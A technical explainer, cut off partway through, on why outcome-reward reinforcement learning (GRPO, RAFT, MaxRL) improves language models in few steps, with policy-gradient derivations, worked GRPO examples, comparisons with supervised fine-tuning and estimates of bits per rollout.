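# How outcome rewards focus reinforcement learning on what determines success, and what this does to sample efficiency

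## Background: learning from outcomes and learning from examples

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system tries something, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In supervised learning, someone supplies examples of the right output and the system learns to reproduce them. Developers of large language models use both. They first train a model to predict very large amounts of text, and later often improve it at mathematics or programming by having it attempt problems and scoring each attempt as a success or failure.

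In training on outcomes, the algorithm gets one success-or-failure score for an attempt that can run to thousands of words, while an example solution supplies a target at every word. Training on outcomes can nevertheless improve a model within tens or hundreds of updates. One proposed explanation is that the effects of features that vary at random between attempts cancel out, while the effects of features that separate success from failure build up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

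### How a language model assigns probability to a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along a response $y$ of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

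Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the RL term for the model as a probability distribution over responses. Any particular long response is improbable. If each of 1,000 tokens has probability 0.99, the exact response comes up about once in 23,000 tries. But many responses reach the correct answer, and their probabilities add up to the pass rate, the chance that the model solves the problem in one attempt.

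### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLVR

Pretraining takes existing text, up to trillions of tokens of it, and raises the log-probability of each token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that objective and swaps the general text for prompts paired with example responses. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

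where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples. Every token contributes a term. If a solution opens with a stock phrase, the loss asks the model to predict that phrase just as it asks for the step that cracks the problem.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example responses. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a setup in which a program checks the result, replacing the learned reward model used in earlier RL on language models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe typical checks, such as comparing the final answer with the known one or running the submitted code against test cases. They also rewarded correct formatting but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The model samples a complete response, called a rollout or an episode, and the checker returns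 an outcome reward $R(x,y)$, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Nobody can differentiate through the checker, so training relies on an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of the expected reward $J$ into an average over sampled rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

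This is the policy gradient. The sum inside it is the score function, the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely. To estimate the gradient, we sample some rollouts, find the direction that makes each one more likely, scale that direction by the rollout's reward, and average the results.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the gradients of SFT and several RL methods as one formula, a weighted sum of score functions. The methods differ only in where the responses come from and how each token is weighted. SFT takes responses from a dataset and gives every token a weight of 1, while RL takes responses from the model itself and weights tokens based on the reward.

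Raw rewards of 0 and 1 give noisy gradient estimates, so practitioners subtract a baseline, such as the average reward on the same prompt, and call the difference the advantage. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the variance without changing the expected gradient.

### One GRPO group, worked through

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, gets its baseline by sampling several rollouts of one prompt and comparing them with each other. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, calls it the most common RL optimiser for open reasoning models. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

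$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. These values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes for GRPO in general. Dividing by $G-1 = 7$ instead of $G = 8$ inside the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.

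Other success counts give quite different weights:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none wrong |

If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the group contributes no reward signal. When only one attempt succeeds, training reinforces it strongly, partly because of the division by the standard deviation. Lambert reports a proposal to drop this division, which is argued to give too much weight to prompts with nearly uniform results. Lambert also notes that without it, a rare success on a hard problem counts for less.

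GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a rollout. In a correct rollout of 900 tokens, all 900 get +1.73, including any detour the model took before finding the answer. Sound steps in a failed rollout get −0.58 along with the mistake. That is crude, but comparing rollouts repairs some of the damage. If all eight open with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence sum to $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, which is zero up to rounding. (The original GRPO objective also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so the cancellation is exact only for rollouts of equal length.)

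### On-policy data, KL divergence and LoRA

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as a human, another model or an older version of the same model. In practice this is a matter of degree. The *DeepSeekMath* team made a single update after each round of sampling. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches with an update on each, so the last update used rollouts from a model 15 updates old. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old, and it clips the ratio to limit how far one update can move the model.

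How much staleness a run tolerates seems to depend heavily on the setup. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write and run Python while reasoning. Training collapsed with four updates per sampling round and stabilised when they switched to fully on-policy updates. To explain the collapse, they point to the tool outputs in the model's context, which are already off-policy because the model did not write them.

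KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy and a reference policy, usually the model before RL, it is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate on a problem from one quarter to one half without changing the relative probabilities among correct responses or among wrong ones. The KL divergence is then about 0.21 bits, the smallest value possible for that increase in pass rate. Many RL objectives include a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, though Lambert observes that researchers working on reasoning increasingly omit it. Researchers also use KL to measure drift from the base model, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did in *RL's Razor*.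 They found that on-policy RL tends towards solutions with a small KL.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a small addition to its weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, up to a scaling constant, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and at rank 1 LoRA trains 8,192 numbers for it. The product $BA$ has an entry for every position in $W$, so these 8,192 numbers can change every weight in the matrix. RL researchers can use LoRA to study how much capacity learning needs by lowering the rank until learning suffers.

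### Counting experience and counting compute

Sample efficiency means improvement per unit of experience, and the unit needs to be named because the same training run can look small in one unit and large in another. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, for example, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 gradient steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so the run processed 332,800 prompts (about 208,000 distinct ones, since it went through the data 1.6 times) and 5.3 million rollouts. If the average rollout had 5,000 tokens, an assumed figure for illustration, that makes about 27 billion tokens.

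Compute is a separate measure from sample efficiency. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate for training on existing text, which is about $6NT$ arithmetic operations for a model with $N$ parameters (weights) and $T$ tokens. For RL, it adds up the compute for generating the rollouts, scoring them with the reference model, and updating the policy. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a full training pass, so each rollout token takes roughly $2N + 2N + 6N = 10N$ operations, compared with $6N$ for an SFT token. The gap in actual time can be wider, because a model generates tokens one after another and the hardware spends much of that time moving data.

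One method can learn faster per training example than another but need more compute to reach similar accuracy. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues ran GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model with either 5 or 64 rollouts per prompt, on grade-school mathematics problems. With 64 rollouts, the model converged faster per training example. With 5, it reached similar accuracy with much less compute, especially on problems it rarely solved at first, and both settings ended at about the same level. Methods can also differ in compute while learning at the same rate per step. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), RL with LoRA progressed almost identically per step to RL on all the weights, but each pass took only a little over two thirds of the operations.

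### The puzzle

In a July 2026 blog post, Beren Millidge discusses why RL on language models works in so few steps. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds to thousands of steps, and Millidge notes strong gains in as few as ten. This is puzzling because RL should be very inefficient when measured in bits of feedback per token. Pretraining computes a loss on every token, while RL gets one number, often binary, at the end of a rollout that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long and takes a lot of compute to generate.

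The result is surprising partly because it is counted in steps. Ten steps at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batch size are 320 prompts and 5,120 rollouts, or about 26 million tokens at the same assumed length. The comparison with pretraining is also unfair, because pretraining starts from random weights while RL starts from a pretrained model. SFT from the same checkpoint is a fairer comparison.

Millidge also argues that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though it supplies a target for every token. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the reward already determines which rollouts are used for fine-tuning. One SFT update on fresh successes is, up to scale, the policy gradient with a 0/1 reward and no baseline. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO outperformed fine-tuning on the current model's correct answers, but GRPO in that experiment also penalised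 bad responses and used graded scores from a learned reward model, so the result cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

These corrections don't explain how a few thousand yes-or-no outcomes, worth at most about one bit each, can visibly improve a model with billions of weights. Millidge suggests, in what he labels speculation, that the few bits in the reward all concern the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern other things and act as noise for the task. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (February 2026). They argued that features that matter correlate with the reward, while the others don't and cancel out over repeated sampling.

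### Three things "concentrated" can mean

People who like this answer tend to say that RL makes concentrated updates. That phrase can refer to at least three claims, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The claim that outcome rewards focus learning on what determines success can be about direction, capacity or sparsity. The claim about direction is that the expected policy gradient points only at what affects reward. This describes an average over many rollouts, and the gradient from any single batch also contains plenty of noise. The claim about capacity is that a few trained numbers are enough to express the change the model needs, which researchers test by shrinking the adapter. The claim about sparsity is that most individual weights finish training with the values they started with, which researchers test by comparing the weights before and after training.

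None of these implies another. Morris and colleagues reached 91% on a grade-school mathematics benchmark by training just 13 numbers, a striking case of low capacity, but their method spreads those numbers through fixed random matrices and so alters whole weight matrices. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found the reverse pattern in ordinary RL runs. Only 5% to 30% of the weights changed, yet the changes had nearly full rank, so no low-rank adapter could reproduce them exactly. (A much smaller change might still have done the same job.)

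The direction in which training pushes a model is separate from how much the model has to learn and how many of its weights change. When a randomly initialised network learns a video game by policy gradient, its expected gradient points towards higher reward, as a language model's does, but the network still has to learn nearly everything, including perception. If we freeze 99% of a language model's weights and run SFT on the rest, very few weights change, but the loss still pushes the model towards every token of every example, including stock phrases.

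## How reward filters the gradient

The claim about direction follows from a few lines of algebra, which hold for any model that assigns probabilities to its responses.

### The policy gradient as a covariance

Write $S(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the score function of a response. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their sum has a gradient of zero:

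$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[S(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Training a model to make one response more likely makes others less likely. Averaged over all the responses the model might write, weighted by their probability, these effects cancel. Training a model on its own unfiltered samples therefore doesn't move it in any particular direction on average, though it can still drift at random.

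The policy gradient is the average of reward times score. Since the score averages to zero, we can subtract the product of the two averages without changing anything, and the result is a covariance:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[R\,S] = \mathbb{E}[R\,S] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[S] = \text{Cov}(R, S)$$

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat this covariance as the quantity that policy-gradient methods estimate. For a 0/1 reward and a pass rate $p$, it becomes

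$$\nabla_\theta J = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{success}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{failure}]\big)$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives the same form for a sampled group, with the observed pass rate in place of $p$. A weight changes on average only if successes and failures would change it differently.

The score also averages to zero for each token, given everything the model has written before it. This makes the filter stricter than a simple correlation with success. Suppose a model often writes "this checks out" after a sound derivation and rarely after a faulty one. The phrase is then much more common in correct rollouts. But among rollouts with the same derivation, those with the phrase succeed no more often than those without it, so the phrase adds nothing to the expected gradient. (The model may still end up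 writing it more often, because it produces more sound derivations.)

Irrelevant behaviour can also change as a side effect, because the same weights produce every token. An update that changes the probability of a decisive token can therefore shift the probabilities of others. The identity describes only what drives the update, so it doesn't limit these side effects.

### Noise in a finite batch, and what a baseline removes

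In a finite batch, the updates to irrelevant features cancel only approximately. Suppose a feature is unrelated to success and its score has variance $\sigma^2$. With a 0/1 reward, a pass rate of $p$ and no baseline, each rollout adds noise with variance $p\sigma^2$, because failed rollouts contribute nothing. Subtracting the pass rate as a baseline reduces this to $p(1-p)\sigma^2$. The baseline therefore removes a fraction $p$ of the noise variance, which is 90% at a pass rate of 90% but only 1% at a pass rate of 1%.

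Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because a constant times the score averages to zero. A baseline matters most when rewards have a large common part. Suppose a task pays 11 for success and 10 for failure, both equally likely, and the score on each weight is ±0.5. The expected gradient on a decisive weight is 0.25, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. Without a baseline, the noise on each irrelevant weight has a standard deviation of about 5.3 per rollout. A baseline of 10.5 reduces that standard deviation to 0.25.

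GRPO's group average includes the rollout being judged. Han and Hu show that, before the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction. A higher learning rate can make up for this.

The remaining noise can substantially lower a model's accuracy. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on procedurally generated counting problems. In one control run, a coin flip decided each rollout's reward. The covariance between reward and score was then zero, so the expected gradient was too. After 300 steps of 64 rollouts each, test accuracy had fallen from 67.3% to 47.7%. The same recipe with the correct reward reached 78.7%. The control was a single run.

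When rollouts from an older policy are reused, weighting each by the ratio of its new to old probability restores the cancellation, but only if the code doesn't clip the ratio. Suppose the current policy uses a certain phrase 50% of the time, and the older policy used it 40% of the time. The ratios are 1.25 for rollouts with the phrase and 0.83 for those without. The weighted average score is $0.4 \times 1.25 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.83 \times 0.5$, which is zero up to rounding. If the code caps ratios at 1.2, the first term drops to 0.24 and the average becomes −0.01. Adding a point of reward to every rollout would then push the model away from the phrase, even though the phrase doesn't affect the reward.

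Practitioners cap the ratios because exact ones can become unmanageable. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the ratio for the whole response is about 21,000. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group average removes the resulting bias when the algorithm uses one ratio per response, but generally not when it uses a separate ratio for each token, as GRPO does. For that case, they propose centring the scores as well. The same problem can arise without stale rollouts, because the software that generates rollouts and the software that computes gradients can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

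### The signal separation argument

Morris and colleagues use this cancellation to explain why RL might need less capacity than SFT. In RL, each pass through the data gives the model several new rollouts per prompt, and nearly all of that text is useless for improving at the task. The useful part is the reward, which separates the features that matter from the rest. An SFT demonstration has no reward, so nothing in the loss separates its useful structure from its incidental details, and the model has to store both. They therefore expected SFT to do worse than RL when very few parameters are trainable, and they tested this in their 13-parameter experiment.

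Millidge makes a similar argument, treating most of the next-token gradient as noise. In a footnote, he adds that the reward signal may also have high variance. He thinks that whether this is better or worse than the noise from next-token prediction probably depends on the training regime and data quality.

The footnote points to a weakness in the comparison, which uses "noise" for two different things. Noise in a policy gradient is random and shrinks as the batch grows, while the irrelevant part of an SFT gradient is systematic. If the demonstrator likes semicolons, a million demonstrations will push the model towards semicolons more reliably than a hundred will.

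### One decisive choice and a hundred irrelevant ones

Suppose, as a toy model, that a response consists of 101 yes-or-no choices. One decides whether the response succeeds, and the other 100 affect only style. Each choice has its own logit, a number that sets the probability of yes, which starts at 0.5. The score on a logit is the choice made (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus the probability of yes, so it starts at either +0.5 or −0.5.

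The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is 0.5. If the model decides correctly, the advantage and the score are both +0.5. If it decides wrongly, both are −0.5. Their product is 0.25 either way. Every rollout therefore pushes the decisive logit by 0.25 in the right direction, while each style logit gets +0.25 or −0.25 at random.

In a single rollout, the 100 style pushes have a combined length of $0.25 \times \sqrt{100} = 2.5$, ten times the signal. Averaging over $n$ rollouts divides this noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 rollouts reduce it to the size of the signal. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) measures noise relative to signal as the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient, which is $100/n$ here.

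By comparison, SFT puts most of the expected gradient on style when the demonstrator always decides correctly and makes each style choice the same way 90% of the time. The expected gradient on each logit is the demonstrator's frequency minus the model's probability, which is 0.5 for the decisive logit and 0.4 for each style logit. The squared lengths are 0.25 for the decision and $100 \times 0.16 = 16$ for the 100 style choices together, so the decision accounts for about 1.5% of the squared gradient, however many demonstrations there are.

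| Rollouts or demonstrations averaged | Decisive share of squared gradient, RL | Decisive share, SFT on the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.5% |

SFT still pushes the decisive logit by 0.5, twice as hard as RL does. When every choice has a separate logit, the style gradients don't interfere, and SFT would learn the decision faster. Dilution slows learning of the decision only when the choices compete, for example because they share a small adapter that cannot represent all of them or because the training code limits the total length of each update. If every update has length 1, SFT moves the decisive logit by 0.12, while RL moves it by about 0.7 with 100 rollouts and by nearly 1 with 10,000.

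### Training on the model's own successes

Suppose we keep the SFT loss but sample responses from the model instead of the demonstrator, and train only on those that succeed. These responses all make the right decision, so the gradient on the decisive logit is 0.5. Their style choices split evenly, so the expected gradient on each style logit is zero. The style choices therefore no longer dilute the expected gradient, even though the loss still covers all 101 choices.

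The result is general. With a 0/1 reward, the average of reward times score equals the pass rate times the average score of the successes. Dividing by the pass rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{success}] = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = \nabla_\theta \log p$$

For a single prompt, one SFT step on successful responses freshly sampled from the model has the same expected direction as the policy gradient and is $1/p$ times as long, where $p$ is the probability of success. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this as a theorem, and Davis and Recht (2025) derive it for rejection sampling, where wrong responses are discarded, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Applying a loss to every token therefore does not by itself dilute the signal.

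This is a serious problem for the signal separation argument as Morris and colleagues state it. To simplify the argument, they assume that the SFT data consist of the model's own successful responses. Under that assumption, the first SFT step points, on average, in the same direction as the first RL step. But their experiments used SFT on answers from the dataset, and they acknowledge that the dynamics may differ when a model trains on its own outputs. The gap they measured may well be real, but it is a gap between RL and imitation of someone else's solutions.

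SFT and RL can still differ in where the responses come from, how often training refreshes them, how it treats failed ones, and how much weight it gives each prompt.

### SFT as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite SFT on outside demonstrations as a policy gradient. For a demonstration $y^\star$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

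The fraction acts as a reward. It is zero for every response except an exact copy of the demonstration, whose reward is one divided by the probability that the model would write it. If the model would write the demonstration once in 23,000 tries, the reward is 23,000.

In this view, SFT has the same filter as RL, but its reward lets almost everything through. It penalizes a misplaced semicolon as much as a wrong answer, so every detail of the demonstration is relevant to the reward and contributes to the covariance.

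Wu and colleagues blame the inverse probability for unstable training and poor generalisation, which is a stronger claim than follows from the identity. The very large reward and the rarity of the response cancel exactly, and an SFT step never samples from the model, so it never uses a weight of 23,000. There is still a milder effect, because SFT pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns low probability. For a yes-or-no choice with probability $q$, the push on the logit is $1-q$, or 0.99 when $q$ is 0.01.

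Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. In the yes-or-no case the push becomes $q(1-q)$, which is about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 maths solutions. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT.

This supports the method more than the theory. The derivation uses weights based on the probability of the whole response, but accuracy stayed at 15.8% when Wu and colleagues tried that. Only weighting by token produced the large gain.

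DFT also failed where the demonstrations contained facts the model lacked. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives little weight to text that is improbable under the model, including facts the model hasn't learned. A detail that is irrelevant to a maths problem can be what the model needs to learn in another task, and someone who chooses SFT data usually wants the model to learn more than a single success criterion would capture.

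### Stale and fresh samples

SFT on successes matches the policy gradient when the successes are sampled, but after an update they no longer represent what the current model would write. They also contain sampling noise. In the toy model, a pool of 100 successes splits each style choice about evenly, give or take five percentage points. Across 100 style logits, these deviations add up to a push of length 0.5, as large as the push on the decision. Repeated passes over the same pool reinforce the same deviations, while those in fresh samples would differ each time and cancel.

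The simplest form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) has this weakness. It samples from the starting model once and trains on only the correct responses. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that such a finite pool makes overfitting more likely. RFT also wastes samples, because the starting model fails more often than an improved one would. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) repeats the sampling and training with the current model.

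This matters for Millidge's claim that RL outperforms iterated SFT on a model's own successes. From that he infers that the objective must explain the difference, since the data are the same. Published comparisons show a large gap when the samples are stale and a small one when training refreshes them:

| Task and starting model | When SFT samples were refreshed | Before training | SFT on own successes | GRPO |
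|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, Qwen3-4B-Base | never | 67.3% | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Counting, Qwen3-4B-Base | three rounds of sampling | 67.3% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | never | 15.9% | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | every iteration | 23.6% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Maths, LLaMA-3.2-3B | every iteration | 13.1% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

The counting results come from Chaudhry, who gave both methods the same prompts and the same checker. Chaudhry searched for good RFT settings over 27 runs but ran GRPO with a single recipe from earlier work. GRPO still scored 10.9 points higher. It also scored 8.4 and 9.2 points higher on two other prompt sets, where both methods had the same 19,200 rollouts. Three rounds of sampling recovered about 30% of the 10.9-point gap, but that estimate is uncertain because moving the same model to a different machine could change its score by up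 to 2.3 points.

Several differences could explain the gap between GRPO and RFT in Chaudhry's comparison. GRPO drew new samples 300 times, learned from failures and used a higher learning rate. RFT also kept every correct response, so most of its training examples came from easier problems. On the mixed set, only 595 of its 7,961 examples came from the hard third of the prompts. Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems, so capping the number of RFT examples per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

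The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B come from Wu and colleagues, who also ran DFT on the same fixed pool of correct responses they used for RFT. DFT reached 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO. At least in this case, the model could learn that much from its own correct responses without a policy gradient.

The last two rows come from *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). They show RAFT++, a version of RAFT that uses clipped probability ratios to correct for slightly stale samples. RAFT++ trains only on successes, yet it scored within a point of GRPO on both models. Plain RAFT reached 52.3% on the larger model. The models and tasks differ across the table, so it doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing the samples. But when the samples are fresh, there is little sign of the large deficit that Millidge describes, which removes most of the support for his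 inference about the objective.

### What failures add

RAFT++ throws failures away, and GRPO learns from them. On average they contain no new direction. The scores of all responses average to zero, so the average score of the failures must point exactly opposite to that of the successes:

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{failure}] = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{success}]$$

Training on failures as well as successes reduces noise. In the toy model, with a pass rate of 50%, it takes 200 rollouts to bring the noise down to the size of the signal using successes alone, and 100 using a baseline to include the failures. The reduction is small on hard problems, where nearly every rollout fails, because the failures mostly repeat what the model usually does.

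Penalising failures also seems to help later in training. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, had dropped much more quickly. They suggest that penalising failures preserves variety, which gives the model more chances to discover other solutions. When they relaxed the upper limit on the probability ratio, RAFT++ kept more of its entropy and performed better in the later stages, which fits their explanation.

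Failures can also hurt training. In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues used a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, without a baseline. If every rollout for a prompt fails, the update lowers the probability of everything the model just wrote. These changes cancel out on average, so they only add noise. Removing such prompts improved training substantially, while removing prompts with only successes helped much less.

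One of their results fits the algebra less well. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also cancels the update when all the prompt's rollouts fail, so it should have helped. In their test, it moved the model further from its starting point without improving the reward. They made more than one update per round of sampling and clipped the ratios, so the exact cancellation doesn't apply, but that alone doesn't explain why only one of the two methods of suppressing updates from these prompts worked.

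As training goes on, more prompts give GRPO no gradient because all their sampled answers get the same reward. In Chaudhry's runs on prompts of mixed difficulty, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained only on prompts chosen in advance for their mixed results than when trained on the full set, so GRPO's selection of prompts probably wasn't why it did better than RFT there.

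### How much each prompt counts

For one prompt, the choice between these methods changes the length of the expected gradient and leaves its direction alone. With several prompts, the lengths matter, because they decide whose gradient dominates the sum. Davis and Recht show that each method maximises a different increasing function of the pass rate. The plain policy gradient maximises the pass rate itself. Averaging the scores of each prompt's successes maximises something close to its logarithm, and GRPO something close to the arcsine of its square root. The slopes of these functions give the weight on each prompt's pass-rate gradient:

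| Pass rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

These values assume an unlimited number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, a prompt with a 1% pass rate yields no success 85% of the time, so the weight in the last column falls from 100 to about 15. The weights also depend on how the code takes the average. If it pools successes from all prompts into one dataset, as RAFT does, easy prompts contribute more examples and the weights return to those of the plain policy gradient.

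Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions over the pass rate. A model that could solve every prompt every time would maximise all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm and introduces MaxRL, which averages the scores of the successes and subtracts the average score of all rollouts to reduce noise. For the group with two successes in eight, MaxRL gives each success an advantage of +3 and each failure −1. The GRPO values were +1.73 and −0.58, in the same three-to-one ratio.

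So MaxRL is close to SFT on fresh successes, with a baseline added, and it did better than GRPO in most of its tests. A small model trained on maze navigation did better with MaxRL at 4 rollouts per prompt than with a standard policy gradient at 128. On two Qwen3 models trained on maths problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. On grade-school maths with a fixed set of problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL didn't overtake it until around 30.

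The same work compares reward with direct supervision on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. The output is a single label, so a demonstration has no style for the model to copy. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary supervised training. The plain policy gradient, with a baseline and a reward of 1 for the right label, hardly improved from its low initial pass rate, even with a very large number of samples per image.

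## How many bits an outcome reward provides

A label on an ImageNet picture identifies the right class, while a reward shows only whether one guess was right. Information theory can measure this difference in bits. Learning that an event with probability $p$ has happened gives $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a fair coin flip gives one bit and a rarer event gives more. By this measure, outcome rewards seem to provide very little information. Toby Ord, Dwarkesh Patel and John Schulman have each made this argument, each using a different unit.

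### Bits per token

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates how many bits a model can learn from each token in pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, so a model that knows their frequencies has only about 11 bits left to learn. Once the model can also use the preceding text, Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain for most of pretraining.

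An outcome reward gives at most about one bit for a whole rollout. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so it got less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that long software tasks take a million tokens per rollout, which would be less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

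At the assumed 5,000 tokens per rollout, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward of one bit per rollout provides 0.0002 bits per token. Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, would provide as much information as the whole reinforcement learning run in 1.8 million tokens, about a dozen novels.

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits and that a model may absorb much less. To check the limit for pretraining, he divides GPT-4's estimated size of $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits by about $10^{13}$ training tokens and gets 3 bits of storage per token. This assumes each weight can hold about 30 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured about 4 bits per weight in a small language model trained to memorise random tokens. If the same figure holds for GPT-4, it could retain only about 0.4 bits per token, which would still leave a very large gap between pretraining and RL.

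### Bits per sample

Patel, a podcaster and writer, asks how much a model can learn from one sample at different pass rates. To keep things simple, he takes an answer that is one token long. If the model gives the right answer probability $p$, a supervised label provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. In RL, the model samples an answer and learns only whether it was right, which provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

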